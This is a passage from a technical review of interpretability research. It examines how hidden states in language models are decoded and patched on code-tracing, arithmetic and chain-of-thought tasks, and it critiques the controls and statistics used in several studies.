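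The same disagreement can also make a program look ready when it isn't. This matters most for the overprocessed class, which contains 6,240 programs for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The name implies that the model had a usable answer that later layers spoiled.

Baseline subtraction can rank the right digit first at the last layer even when the model outputs a wrong one. A program can therefore count as overprocessed even though there are no later layers that could have spoiled its answer. Subtraction can have the same effect at earlier layers, where CSD may return 5 although the patched run would have output 1.

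If both methods succeed by luck on a program that the model answers wrongly, the program also lands in the overprocessed class, as if the model had lost a correct answer. The same luck on a correctly answered program only adds to the resolved cases. Two independent guessers would put about a quarter of wrongly answered programs in the overprocessed class. The actual share is clearly higher, at 48 percent, but the comparison also suggests that the class could contain many false positives.

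On some overprocessed programs, the model may have gotten only the format of the answer wrong. Chen and colleagues examined 112 of these programs closely, and in 28 of them the model's output wasn't a digit. The right digit could still have ranked above the other digits in those 28 cases.

For the other 84 programs, they applied the logit lens at every layer to see when the wrong digit overtook the right one for good. They found such a point in 82 programs, and in 65 of these it was between layers 22 and 27. The logit lens uses neither a transfer nor baseline subtraction, so this is independent evidence that the right digit was ahead of the wrong one until late in the model. Overprocessing therefore seems to happen in many of these programs, though the total size of the class remains uncertain.

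A stricter definition could require joint success below the last layer, a correct answer from CSD both with and without subtraction, and a digit as the model's output. It would probably cover fewer cases, but the name would fit them better.

### What a wrong answer can still contain

A linear probe that is right where the model is wrong might suggest that the model had the answer and threw it away. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* shows why this doesn't follow. Let $Z$ be the correct answer, $R$ the final hidden state, $S$ the logits of the possible answers, and $\hat Z$ the answer with the highest logit. The model computes $S$ from $R$, and $\hat Z$ from $S$. No step can add information about $Z$ that wasn't there before, so

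$$H(Z\mid R)\;\le\;H(Z\mid S)\;\le\;H(Z\mid \hat Z).$$

$H(Z\mid X)$ is the uncertainty about $Z$ that remains for an ideal decoder with access to $X$. A probe that beats the model's output only shows that this uncertainty differs between the hidden state and the output. The information may be lost between the state and the logits, or the logits may still contain it and only picking the highest one discards it.

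The earlier toy example, with logits 0 and $Z-2$, is a case of the latter. If both labels are equally common, the uncertainties are 0, 0 and 1 bit. The second logit is $-2$ for one label and $-1$ for the other, so a decoder given only the logits would do as well as a probe on the state.

The argument carries over to CSD at any layer. For a given question line, the patched logits depend only on the copied state, so

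$$H(Z\mid h^{\ell})\;\le\;H(Z\mid z_{\text{patch}}^{\ell})\;\le\;H(Z\mid \hat t_C^{\ell}).$$

When the probe is right at layer 5 and CSD is wrong, the remaining layers may have lost the answer, or they may have kept it but ranked it second. A fairer comparison would be to train a second classifier on CSD's logits, with the same programs and labels as the probe. If this classifier matched the probe at layer 5, the remaining layers would have preserved what the probe found, and the gap between the probe and CSD at that layer would come only from CSD taking the highest-scoring digit.

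*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* made this comparison on ordinary outputs of Pythia-1.4B. Each prompt contained six entities paired with tasks, then distracting text and a question about one entity's task. On 193 questions the fully trained model got wrong, a decoder of the final state was right 14.0 percent of the time and a decoder of the logits 18.1 percent. The paper found no detectable advantage for the state. This is a weak test, because the decoders had only 20 training examples per answer, and picking at random from the six tasks in the prompt would be right 16.7 percent of the time.

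Probes can be useful even if the logits contain the same information. *Legible Failures* (2026), an earlier study of this kind of task, used a probe to correct the model. Whenever the probe's answer differed from the model's, the method moved the hidden state from the model's answer towards the probe's and reran the remaining layers. Accuracy rose by 16.8 percentage points on average. The method didn't require the right answer in advance, but it turned some correct outputs into wrong ones when the probe was wrong.

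The task closest to the preprint's programs comes from *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, in which six models had to track a variable's value through Python code. When the models were wrong, probes recovered the right value 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as a random choice among the candidates would. The right value was the model's second choice in 29 to 41 percent of cases. The probe didn't beat the model's own logits in any of the six.

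## Tests of whether the decoded state affects the output

Even if a probe and CSD both recover the right answer from a hidden state, the model's output may not depend on that state. Suppose that after layer 13 the state at the quotation mark encodes the 5, but attention in layer 20 copies the 5 from the program again, overwriting the stored value. CSD would succeed at layer 13 because the stripped prompt has no program from which attention could overwrite that value. But in the full run, the model would output 5 regardless of what the state contained at layer 13.

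To test whether the output depends on the decoded state, an investigator has to change the state in the full run and see whether the output changes. The clearest test uses two programs of the same form, one returning 5 and the other 7. The investigator copies the state after layer 13 from the second program's run into the first's, leaving the first program in context. If the output changes to 7, it depends on the state. If it stays at 5, the model can get the answer from the program without that state. Liang and colleagues ran a similar test by exchanging intermediate entities in their looped transformers.

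Chen and colleagues report no such swap. They tested the hidden states of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B in other ways, which support weaker conclusions.

### Moving the state to a neutral prompt

The first test includes the transfer described earlier, which puts the state from the first jointly correct layer into the line `# The value of x is "` without baseline subtraction. Chen and colleagues also transferred states from two, four and eight layers below it and from two and four layers above it. The table gives the percentage of transfers that produced the right digit.

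| Program family | 2, 4 and 8 layers below (average) | First jointly correct layer | 2 and 4 layers above (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a value along | 5.1 | 31.5 | 50.9 |
| Arithmetic | 5.6 | 27.8 | 29.6 |
| Conditions | 17.2 | 43.9 | 50.5 |
| Function calls | 4.9 | 28.3 | 31.4 |
| Loops | 9.9 | 19.8 | 26.6 |
| Unrolled loops | 13.3 | 31.7 | 32.2 |

The rate rises by an average of 21.2 percentage points at the first jointly correct layer, but about 70 percent of the states there still fail to transfer.

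The rise may follow from how Chen and colleagues define the layer, although they argue that it doesn't because the prompt and the scoring are different. The neutral prompt repeats the original question line except for the variable's name, so a state that decodes correctly in one prompt will tend to do so in the other. The definition selects the first layer whose state passes both tests, so the state at every lower layer has failed at least one.

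This selection alone could produce a rise. Suppose nothing changes from layer to layer, the probe is always right, and CSD succeeds on 30 percent of states by luck. Suppose also the neutral prompt gives the right digit for 30 percent of the states where CSD succeeds and 8 percent of the others. The transfer rate would then be 8 percent at layers before the first jointly correct layer, 30 percent at that layer, and about 15 percent at layers after it.

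The actual rates keep rising above the layer in all six families. Luck at a single layer would make them fall again, so it can't be the main explanation. Luck that persists from one layer to the next could still contribute, as could a gradual improvement with depth. Averaged over the families, the rate rises by about 6 points between the last two columns, which are three layers apart on average. At that pace, the nearly five layers between the first two columns would account for about 10 of the 21 points.

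An investigator could measure the effect of depth by repeating the test with each program assigned another program's first jointly correct layer. Any remaining rise would not depend on the program's own first jointly correct layer.

When the preprint had its original title, Chen and colleagues reasoned that if the first jointly correct layer were "causally privileged", transfers should succeed much more often there than at other layers. The higher success rates at later layers don't fit that prediction. In any case, the transfer takes place in a run without the program, so it can't show whether the full run uses the state.

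### Blending the earlier state back in

The second test does change the full run. In overprocessed programs (some of which the scoring may have put in this class by mistake), Chen and colleagues mixed the state from the first jointly correct layer $\ell$ into the state $k$ layers higher:

$$\tilde h^{\ell+k}=(1-\alpha)\,h^{\ell+k}+\alpha\,h^{\ell},\qquad \alpha=0.3$$

With $k=2$, this corrected an average of 47.8 percent of the outputs across the families. The average fell to about 35 percent for $k=4$ and 26 percent for $k=6$.

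They interpret the blend as restoring an answer that later layers had begun to destroy. The arithmetic allows a simpler description. Each layer adds to the state below it, so $h^{\ell+2}=h^{\ell}+u$, where $u$ is everything that the two layers in between have added. Therefore

$$0.7\,(h^{\ell}+u)+0.3\,h^{\ell}=h^{\ell}+0.7\,u.$$

The blend keeps the earlier state in full, as the original run did, and weakens the two layers' additions by 30 percent. This would help if those layers were erasing the right answer, adding a competing one, or causing errors in the later layers. Direct replacement, which worked much less often, in effect removes $u$ altogether. The additions therefore seem to contain something the model needs, although part of the failure comes from the change in the state's length.

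The timing also makes it less clear that the blend restores an answer. The first jointly correct layer is halfway up the model on average, so a typical blend would act around layer 16. If the programs in the logit-lens analysis are typical, the wrong digit usually doesn't take a lasting lead until layer 22 or later. The blend would then work by changing what the later layers do, well before the error becomes visible.

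As a control, they applied the same blend to programs the model had answered correctly. They selected 50 overprocessed and 25 correctly answered programs per family, though some had too few layers left for the larger steps. The next table compares the answers the blend corrected with those it made wrong. It also includes the third test, on programs from the unresolved class.

| Program family | Overprocessed: corrected (%) | Right answers spoiled by the same blend (%) | Unresolved: corrected (%) | Right answers spoiled by the same blend (%) |
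|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a value along | 67.3 | 4.0 | 34.0 | 0.0 |
| Arithmetic | 39.6 | 40.0 | 22.0 | 0.0 |
| Conditions | 52.2 | 8.0 | 38.0 | 0.0 |
| Function calls | 36.7 | 29.2 | 22.0 | 0.0 |
| Loops | 45.8 | 32.0 | 30.0 | 16.0 |
| Unrolled loops | 44.9 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 4.0 |

Chen and colleagues take the control programs' higher accuracy after the blend as evidence against a general correcting effect. But the control programs started at 100 percent accuracy and the overprocessed ones at zero, so the controls would probably have stayed ahead even if the blend corrected errors of every kind. Because the control programs started with correct answers, they can be used to measure how much damage the blend does, but not how it affects wrong answers in general.

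For programs that only pass a value along, the blend corrects many answers and spoils few, which suggests that it does more than disturb the model. For arithmetic, it spoils the same percentage of right answers as it corrects of wrong ones. A random disturbance should spoil answers more easily than it corrects them, since only one digit is right. But in an overprocessed program the right digit may rank a close second, so a small disturbance could correct the answer. The samples are also small. With 50 programs, a rate near 40 percent has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

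The preprint does not report the obvious control, which is blending in the state of an unrelated program. For programs that should return 5, this could be a state from a program that returns 7. If that state corrected just as many outputs to 5, the repair would not depend on the answer in the state. If it changed the outputs to 7, that would be good evidence that the model uses the answer.

An unrelated state would be an imperfect control because it would add new content, while the original blend only weakens $u$. An investigator should therefore also weaken the additions of two other layers by 30 percent, or add a random vector with the same length as $0.3\,u$ to the state.

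### Re-injecting the first probe-correct state

For unresolved programs, Chen and colleagues took the state from the first layer where the probe was correct and blended it into layer 24, 25 or 26 of the same run, again with $\alpha=0.3$. Blending at layer 24 corrected 22 to 38 percent of the wrong outputs, depending on the family. They conclude that for some programs the early state contains information that can still support the right answer.

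There is a less interesting explanation. The first probe-correct layer is around layer 4 on average, and hidden states generally grow longer with depth. Chen and colleagues found that even states from the first jointly correct layer were much shorter than late ones. If the early state is short enough to ignore, the blend is roughly $0.7\,h^{24}$. Let $u'$ be what the last three layers add to it. The final normalisation removes any overall factor, so the result is equivalent to

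$$0.7\,h^{24}+u'\;\sim\;h^{24}+1.43\,u'.$$

The last layers get 43 percent more weight relative to everything below them. That alone could reverse a close decision between two digits. Multiplying the late state by 0.7 without adding anything would test this.

This explanation is worth checking for two reasons. First, the average repair rate is nearly the same at layer 24 (28 percent) and layer 26 (26 percent), although only one layer remains above layer 26. If the early state needed more processing, the repair rate should be higher when more layers remain. Second, CSD failed on these same early states by definition, since otherwise the programs would have had a jointly correct layer. In CSD, more than twenty layers of processing typically did not produce the answer from the early state, so it would be surprising if one layer could extract it. The program and the rest of the late state, which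 are present here but not in CSD, may have supplied what was missing.

The control programs kept 84 to 100 percent of their right answers at layer 24, so the blend does little damage. But the model may already have been much surer of those answers. Chen and colleagues also tried $\alpha=0.5$ and chose 0.3 because it best balanced repairs against damage. Here too, they don't report blending in an unrelated program's state, so they haven't shown that the repairs depend on the answer in the early state.

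### Where a wrong digit overtakes the right one

Chen and colleagues also looked for the part of the model that caused the wrong digit to take over in the 82 overprocessed programs where the logit lens had located a takeover. The takeover happened most often at layer 22 (25 cases).

The lead of the wrong digit is easy to divide among the model's components. Let $\gamma$ be the scale vector of the final normalisation and $r$ the length by which it divides the state. Then

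$$z_{\text{wrong}}-z_{\text{right}}=\frac{d\cdot h^{L-1}}{r},\qquad d=\gamma\odot\big(W_U[\text{wrong}]-W_U[\text{right}]\big).$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the vectors element by element. The last state is a sum of contributions from attention and MLPs, so each contribution $a^{j}$ or $m^{j}$ pushes towards the wrong digit to the extent that it points along $d$. At the layer where the wrong digit took over, attention was the main cause in 53 programs and the MLP in 29.

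To test this attribution, the researchers removed only the part of a contribution that points along $d$ and let the run continue. In the 53 programs attributed to attention, removing it from attention at that one layer corrected 17.0 percent of the outputs, and removing it from every attention contribution up to the last layer corrected 18.9 percent. Removing it from the MLP corrected 9.4 percent. The preprint gives no separate rates for the other 29 programs, where the MLP matters more, but its totals imply that removing the MLP's part corrected eight of them and removing attention's part corrected two. The attribution predicts fairly well which removal will help.

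The effects are small, though, even where the location seems clearest. Chen and colleagues attributed all 32 takeovers at layers 22 and 23 to attention. Removing attention's push at the takeover layer corrected only one of the 32 outputs, and continuing the removal through the last layer corrected two. They infer that several late layers together produce the wrong answer.

Removing a random direction corrected nothing, but this control is easy to pass because a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions has almost no effect on the difference between two particular digits. The direction $d$ is chosen with knowledge of the right answer, and the direct effect of removing a push along it always favours that answer.

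The late takeover appears in all sixteen models, but the component responsible varies. On average, attention accounts for 67 percent of late takeovers in the Qwen2.5 base models, 51 percent in the Qwen2.5-Coder models, 25 percent in DeepSeek-Coder and 12.5 percent in the Llama family. These shares come from dividing the logits among the components, not from removing any component.

Chen and colleagues attribute takeovers to a component only in models for which the logit lens at the last layer matches the model's own output on at least 90 percent of the programs. Four of the sixteen models fail this test. At the last layer, the lens is the same calculation as the output, so the two should match, and a failure suggests an error in how the code handles those models.

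*Deeper is Not Always Better* (Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern outside code. It reports that early layers form coarse guesses and middle layers refine them, but that the final layers can push predictions towards generic tokens or ones that alignment training favours.

### What late MLPs contribute to loops

The comparison between loops and unrolled loops has the strongest controls in the preprint. Chen and colleagues transplanted MLP outputs from a loop run into the matching unrolled run, as described earlier, and also tried three variants on the same 70 pairs.

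| What they transplanted | Logit gap closed (%) | Outputs corrected |
|---|---|---|
| MLP outputs at layers 25 and 26, from the matching loop | 82.6 | 13 of 70 |
| MLP output at layer 26, from the matching loop | 59.8 | 1 of 70 |
| Attention output at layer 26, from the matching loop | 10.9 | 0 of 70 |
| MLP output at layer 26, from an unrelated program | 29.5 | 0 of 70 |

The preprint tests the unrelated donor only at layer 26, so the fair comparison is with the matching donor at that layer. The unrelated program closes about half as much of the gap as the matching one, and the two differ by one corrected output (one against none). The 13 corrections, or 18.6 percent, come from transplanting two layers at once, and the preprint reports no result for an unrelated donor in that setup.

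A transplant from an unrelated program may close part of the gap because late MLPs raise the scores of digits in general. The measure tracks only the right digit's logit, so a rise shared by all ten digits would count as progress. Such a rise would not help the right digit overtake a wrong one, which may be one reason so few outputs change. A donor program that returns the same digit through a different calculation would also be a useful test. If it worked as well as the matching loop, the transplant would have transferred the digit but nothing specific to loops.

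The loop's advantage must begin before the late MLP output that Chen and colleagues call its source. Both runs use the same MLP weights, and an MLP processes only the state at its own position, so its outputs can differ only if the states it receives already differ. That difference ultimately comes from attention, which brings in different information from the two program texts. The MLPs seem to turn this earlier difference into a higher score for the right digit, which fits the preprint's narrower description of them as consolidating the answer. The result covers one model and one type of loop.

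### Giving a late state more layers

Re-injecting an early state near the output is an unusual way to fix a calculation that didn't finish in time, because fewer layers remain to process the state than before. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) had earlier tried the reverse, which they call back-patching, in *Hopping Too Late*. They take a state from a later layer, put it into a lower layer at the same position of the same prompt, and let the model continue, so the state passes through some of the layers a second time.

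"Hopping Too Late" used two-step factual questions, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model must identify John Lennon and then recall his wife. Decoding with Patchscopes typically revealed the intermediate answer (Lennon) in the lower layers, at the last token of "Imagine", and the final answer in higher layers, at the end of the prompt. Its hypothesis was that the first step sometimes finishes so late that the remaining layers no longer hold the fact needed for the second. In four of the six models tested, the intermediate answer did appear later on average in failed questions, but in the other two it appeared slightly earlier.

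The repair test used questions that the model got wrong even though it could answer each step separately. Back-patching corrected 32 to 66 percent of them, depending on the model and the position.

As with the Patchscopes result on two-step questions, a question counted as repaired if any pair of source and target layers gave the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs. If each pair had a 0.1 percent chance of giving the right answer, independently of the others, about 39 percent of the questions would count as repaired. Neighbouring pairs aren't independent, so this overstates the effect, but it shows how much a search over layers can raise the repair rate. The same rule makes the control on correctly answered questions uninformative. Their accuracy stayed at 100 percent, which only means that at least one pair left each right answer intact. Biran and colleagues report no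 test with unrelated vectors.

The pattern of successful layer pairs is more convincing than the total. At the end of the prompt, repairs mostly came from moving a late state into a low layer, as one would expect if the model had run out of suitable layers. However, inserting a state at a low layer also leaves more layers in which any disturbance could change the answer. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching isn't a practical way to answer questions, because one would have to know in advance which layers to use.

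Back-patching would be a natural test for the preprint's unresolved programs. If the model only needs more layers to resolve them, moving a late state to an earlier layer should help more than moving an early state to a later layer. Choosing one pair of layers on some programs and testing it on others would avoid the problem with the search.

### Repairs with matched and mismatched donors

Dai, Wang and Xie (2026), in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, compared what a probe can read with what a replacement can repair in models that process both images and text. The models saw cards showing the cost, weight, colour, type and compatibility of several items, and had to choose a set that met all the constraints. Qwen2.5-VL-3B read all 8,000 cards correctly one at a time, but when it saw eight cards together, it chose a valid set only 5.75 percent of the time.

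Linear probes on the state at the end of the prompt predicted which items belonged to the valid set better than chance. With eight cards, their scores ranged from 0.685 to 0.729 across four models, where 0.5 is guessing. Probes for whether the model would answer correctly scored only 0.521 to 0.611. So the states contained some information about the solution even though the models nearly always failed. They may not have contained a complete solution, because separate predictions about each item need not form a valid set.

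For the repair test, Dai and colleagues altered one card outside the solution to look attractive while remaining incompatible with the others. They kept the problems that the model solved with the original card but failed with the altered one. In the run with the altered card, they replaced the hidden states at every prompt position after one layer with states from either the original version (a matched donor) or another problem (a mismatched donor).

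With four cards, matched states from layer 0, the lowest layer of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, repaired 95.96 percent of 99 failures, and mismatched states repaired none. Matched states repaired 87.88 percent at layer 24 but only 3.03 percent at layer 27, about the same as the 2.02 percent for mismatched states. The mismatched results show that a disturbance of this size doesn't correct answers by itself. The preprint's blends lack this comparison. The repairs don't show that the matched states already held the solution, because replacing every position near the bottom of the model amounts to giving it the original cards.

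The drop at layer 27 also does not show that the model has made its decision by then. From the replaced layer upwards, the end of the prompt receives exactly what it would have received in the original run, so the first token of the answer must be the same whichever layer the investigator replaces. But the answer names several items, and each later token passes through all the layers, attending to the altered cards in the layers below the replacement. By layer 27, these tokens have probably taken in the misleading card. CSD avoids this complication because its answers are a single token. Dai and colleagues likewise treat the range of successful layers as a property of the intervention, not as the place where the error begins. The range also varies between models: the advantage of matched states disappears at about 60 percent of depth in Gemma-3-4B but lasts to at least 85 percent in InternVL3-8B.

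Replacing the states at only some positions shows how widely the useful information is spread. In the early layers of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, replacing those at the image positions was enough. At layer 24, the advantage of matched over mismatched states was 37.4 percentage points for the image positions, 36.4 for the remaining positions, and 87.9 for all positions together. The combined advantage exceeds the sum of the other two, so some repairs required states from both groups.

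## Decoding states taken from written reasoning

A model must answer each program in CUE-Bench with the very next token. Many models do better if they first write out steps, called a chain of thought. CSD copies a hidden state from one position, but a chain of 200 tokens offers 200 positions to copy from. At nearly all of them, the next token is not the answer but another part of the text, such as "then" or "+", so a state can determine what the model writes next without determining its answer.

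### Patching single states into a direct-answer prompt

*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) tests whether one hidden state from a chain of thought is enough to produce the answer. It uses Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems.

The model first solves a problem step by step. The researchers store the state at every token it writes, in every second layer and the last one. For each stored state, they give the model the same problem again, but tell it to state only the final number. In this run they replace the state at the last position of the prompt with the stored state, at the layer it came from, and let the model write up to 400 tokens. The patch succeeds if the last number in the output is correct.

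With the direct prompt and no patch, Llama answered 8.7 percent of the problems correctly and Qwen 19.8 percent. When the models wrote out their steps, they reached 84.6 and 89.2 percent. At least one patch led to the right answer for 99.5 percent of the problems on Llama and 99.7 percent on Qwen. Llama's chain was wrong on 211 problems, and at least one patch led to the right answer on 205 of them. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that a single state often contains enough information to solve the problem, even when its chain ends in a wrong answer.

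The average patch did much less well. The table gives the percentage of patches that succeeded, by the origin of the state.

| Origin of the copied state | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No patch (direct prompt) | 8.7 | 19.8 |
| Early layers | 19.6 | 24.9 |
| Middle layers | 31.4 | 27.9 |
| Late layers | 30.0 | 33.8 |
| First quarter of the chain | 33.6 | 36.0 |
| Last quarter of the chain | 22.0 | 23.2 |
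| Verbs | 41.8 | 47.4 |
| People and things in the problem | 36.1 | 39.6 |
| Results of calculations | 19.2 | 11.9 |
| Numbers that enter a calculation | 13.2 | 11.5 |

Patches from verbs did best on both models. On Qwen, patches from numbers did worse than no patch at all, even though the model has just worked something out at those positions. Mehrafarin and colleagues infer that the model often encodes what it needs in the wider context of the sentence and not only in the mathematical notation. But patches from verbs may simply be better at getting the model to write.

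### What a successful patch transfers

The figures of 99.5 and 99.7 percent come from a large search. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* reports that Llama's chains on GSM8K average about 172 tokens. With 16 layers, that makes about 2,750 patches per problem. Even if each patch had only a 0.2 percent chance of success, independently of the others, at least one would succeed for 99.6 percent of the problems.

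Real patches aren't independent, and their success rates are far higher than 0.2 percent. Even on the problems where Llama's chain was wrong, 12.6 percent of patches succeeded on average. So the states have some effect, but the headline figure is very weak evidence about any one of them. CSD's search over layers is about a hundred times smaller.

The second run also still includes the problem text, which CSD removes, so the state only has to supply what the direct prompt lacks. Llama solves 84.6 percent of the problems when it is allowed to write out steps, so the state could be doing little more than causing it to start writing them.

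Patches at the top layer show how small this push can be. A state inserted there passes through no further layers, and no later position can attend to it, because attention in each layer reads the output of the layer below. The patch can therefore change only the first output token, which is the answer in CSD but the next token of the chain here. Typing that token for the model would have the same effect. Yet on Qwen the top layer had the highest success rate, 35.3 percent, so patching a lower layer did no better than supplying a single token.

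In one published Llama example, the patch is at the top layer. In the problem, someone buys a house for \$80,000 and spends \$50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150 percent. The chain of thought gave a profit of \$120,000. After the patch, the model began with "increases the value of the house to \$200,000" and arrived at the correct \$70,000. This solution can't have reached the output from the copied state, so the model worked it out from the problem once it had a different opening.

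This would also explain the advantage of verbs. An output that opens with a verb has to continue as a sentence, which may become a calculation, while one that opens with a number can stop there. A patch at a lower layer can carry more information, because later positions can attend to what the remaining layers compute from it. But the outputs suggest that much of the benefit comes from new reasoning. On Llama, patched runs that wrote out full reasoning were right 62.5 percent of the time, and those that wrote only equations were right 51.8 percent of the time. Runs that answered in fewer than ten tokens were right 10.8 percent of the time, barely more than the 8.7 percent for the unpatched prompt. These immediate answers are the closest equivalent to what CSD measures.

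Patches from numbers led to an immediate answer in 69 to 81 percent of cases. Even when they produced full reasoning, it was correct less often than full reasoning from verb patches. Mehrafarin and colleagues take this as evidence that the states at numbers contain less useful information.

They also looked for single locations that work across many problems, such as one position in the chain at layer 17. With the two longest limits on output length, the best location in the first quarter of the chain gave correct answers to 71 and 80 percent of the problems. No location in the later quarters exceeded 24 percent. But the states in the first quarter precede most of the calculations, and 80 percent is close to the 84.6 percent that Llama achieves with an ordinary step-by-step prompt. A patch that only switched the model back to writing out steps would produce about the same result. When the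 output had to stay under 25 tokens, the last quarter did best, but only after a search over at least 50 locations.

To check that the content of the states matters, the researchers replaced successful patches with partly or wholly random vectors of the same length:

$$\tilde h=\lVert h\rVert\left(\alpha\,\hat h+\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\;\hat u\right)$$

Here $\hat h$ is the direction of the original state and $\hat u$ is a random direction perpendicular to it. The experiment used Llama and covered about 65,000 patches from 100 problems.

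| Similarity to the original state, $\alpha$ | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches that still succeed (%) | 100 | 82.5 | 67.0 | 33.3 | 20.7 |

The steady fall shows that the direction of the state matters. But a completely random vector still led to the right answer in a fifth of cases. The test also left out all patches that had failed, because noise might turn some of them into successes by chance. Interpreting the 99.5 percent requires knowing how often such chance successes occur. An investigator could measure this by repeating the whole search with random vectors and counting the problems that at least one of them solves.

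Inserting a random vector also can't show whether a state holds the solution or gets the model to write a sentence, because a random vector does neither. Inserting a state from another problem could show which it is. If the state at "find" in a problem about pears worked as well in a problem about bamboo as a state from the bamboo problem's own chain, the patch would have transferred a way of proceeding, much as a task vector does, and nothing specific to the problem.

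CSD avoids the new reasoning because it reads only a single token. It could still use the random-vector control, inserting random vectors above the question line to measure how often the procedure returns the right digit when the state contains no information.

### Directions built from successful patches

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, by two of the same researchers, labels states by the outcomes of such patches. A state is "recovering" if patching it into the direct prompt gives the right answer, and "failed" if it doesn't. The researchers labelled the states of 9,120 questions from 25 tasks, including arithmetic, logic puzzles and film recommendations. On average, 17 percent of the states were labelled recovering on Llama and 28 percent on Qwen.

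For each question they averaged the recovering states at one late layer into $c^+$ and the failed ones into $c^-$, and formed the direction

$$d\;\propto\;c^+-0.5\,c^-.$$

They then ran the direct prompt and turned its last state to point along $d$, without changing its length. They made this change once, before the model wrote anything.

| Accuracy over 25 tasks (%) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
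|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 46 | 52 |
| Written steps | 69 | 77 |
| State turned towards $c^+$ | 80 | 82 |
| State turned towards $d$ | 85 | 86 |
| State turned towards $c^-$ | 9 | 16 |
| State turned towards the task's average $d$ | 46 | 50 |

With $d$, the models wrote an average of 19 tokens per question, compared with 197 and 245 for the full chains. The paper concludes that most questions have a direction that leads the model to the right answer, and that writing out the chain isn't the shortest way to reach it.

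Such directions exist, but the method needs the right answer to find them, because the answer decides which states go into which average. Consider a yes-or-no question. Suppose every state is $b+g$ or $b-g$, where $b$ is the same for all of them, $g$ pushes the model towards "yes" and the sign is random. The states then contain no information about the question. If the right answer is "yes", the states with $+g$ are the recovering ones, and

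$$c^+-0.5\,c^-=(b+g)-0.5\,(b-g)=0.5\,b+1.5\,g.$$

If the right answer is "no", the sign of $g$ flips. In both cases the direction points to the right answer, and the push is three times as large relative to $b$ as it is in any single state.

The results on Boolean Expressions, where the model has to say whether a logical formula is true, look much like this. With $d$, both models answered every question correctly in two or three tokens. With $c^-$, they were right on only 7 and 13 percent, so the same sorting leads them to the wrong answer almost as reliably. This didn't happen on Navigate, which also has two options, where Llama still got 51 percent right with $c^-$. For tasks with more options, an investigator could pick a wrong answer, sort the states by whether they lead to it, and see how often the resulting direction produces it. If it did so about 85 percent of the time, the high accuracy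 would reflect how easily one can steer the model rather than what it had worked out.

Sorting can't supply the answer so easily when the answer could be any number. On Multistep Arithmetic, Llama's accuracy rose from 0.4 to 82 percent with $d$, but the model wrote 55 tokens on average and did the calculation in them. The average direction also helped most on this task, reaching 48 percent. Part of the gain therefore seems to come from a push to write out steps, which is common to all these problems, and the rest is specific to the question.

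According to the paper, the method is limited in practice because each direction requires the question's own chain and labels. A first attempt to predict the direction from the direct prompt alone brought no improvement.

The linear probes in the same study don't need the answers to the questions they are tested on. They separated recovering states from failed ones with mean scores of 0.84 on Llama and 0.80 on Qwen, where guessing would score 0.5. Early states recover more often than late ones, so a probe might score well only by estimating a state's position. To test this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained new probes, which scored 0.55 and 0.53. The researchers didn't control for the type of word, and a probe that recognised verbs would have an advantage too.

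Probes trained on one task also scored above chance on another in 587 of 600 pairings for each model, with mean scores of 0.66 and 0.63. They are very unlikely to be detecting the answer, since the tasks have different questions and different kinds of answer. They more likely detect a tendency to make the model continue in a useful way.

### The next name and the final answer

A probe can avoid the problem of new reasoning because the model writes nothing after the measurement. But in the middle of a chain, the probe may be detecting the word the model is about to write. Han and colleagues trained two probes of the same kind on the same states, one to predict the next name, $M$, and the other to predict the eventual answer, $F$. Just before the model wrote a wrong candidate's name, the probes could read that name but could barely read the eventual answer.

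With $K$ candidates, guessing gets $F$ right with probability $1/K$. For $M$, always a wrong candidate, they used the stricter $1/(K-1)$, because a probe might learn only to rule out the right candidate. The difference between the two probes is then

$$\Delta=\Big[\mathrm{Acc}(M)-\mathbb E\tfrac{1}{K-1}\Big]-\Big[\mathrm{Acc}(F)-\mathbb E\tfrac1K\Big].$$

On a set of artificial logic puzzles, the difference was 69.6 percentage points with Qwen3.5-4B and 57.5 points with Llama 3.1 8B.

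The timing supports the same interpretation. A probe could recover the answer only 18.2 percent of the time sixteen tokens before Qwen first wrote it in its conclusion. This rose to 39.3 percent at four tokens before and 85.7 percent at one token before, then fell to 38.9 percent two tokens after the answer. An investigator who looked only at the token before the answer might conclude from the strong signal that the model had reached a decision, but the signal may be there only because the model is about to write the word.

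A low score for the final answer could also mean that the probe is too insensitive. To test this, Han and colleagues added the right candidate's vector to the states at various strengths. The probe found the answer 22.1 percent of the time on the unaltered states, 24.9 percent with the vector added at a thirtieth of full strength, and 31.7 percent at a tenth. Since even a thirtieth raised the score, any natural signal of this form must be very weak. The model could still represent the answer in some other form.

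Qwen3-8B showed the opposite result on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. This time the probe could use all the states up to the chosen position. It beat a baseline that always gave the most common letter by 23.0 percentage points when predicting the next option mentioned, and by 62.8 points when predicting the final answer. Before the model had mentioned any option, the gain for the final answer was already 40.2 points. The probe was predicting the model's answer rather than the correct one, since on the 102 questions the model got wrong, it gave the model's answer 79.8 percent of the time and the correct answer 11.5 percent.

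The two gains aren't fully comparable, because the final answer stays the same throughout a chain while the next option keeps changing. Normalising for this didn't change which gain was larger. The model, task, positions and probe all differ from those used for the logic puzzles, and Han and colleagues can't say which difference reverses the result. They tried to vary the model and the task separately, but the probes for the next name failed to train properly on the puzzles.

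Their causal tests were also inconclusive. In one, they shifted the state just before the written answer towards a different candidate, as measured by the probe. This changed none of 400 answers, so they discarded the method. In the other, they replaced the layer-20 state just before one name with the state from just before another name in the same chain. The model then wrote the other name 70.0 percent of the time, compared with 8.6 percent when the replacement came from a random position. The eventual answer changed in only 0.5 percent of cases, compared with 0.3 percent without intervention.

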